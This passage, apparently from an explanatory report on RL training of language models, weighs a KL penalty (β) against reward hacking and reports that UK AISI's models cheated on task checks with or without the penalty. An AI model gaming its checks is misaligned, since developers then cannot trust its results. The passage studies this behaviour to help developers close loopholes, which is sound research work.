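Restoring a weak penalty would not stop agents from cheating, because UK AISI's models cheated with or without one. A β large enough to outweigh the reward for cheating would also discourage the unfamiliar reasoning that DAPO's developers wanted their model to learn. For these tasks, developers would gain more from closing loopholes in the checks than from tuning β.
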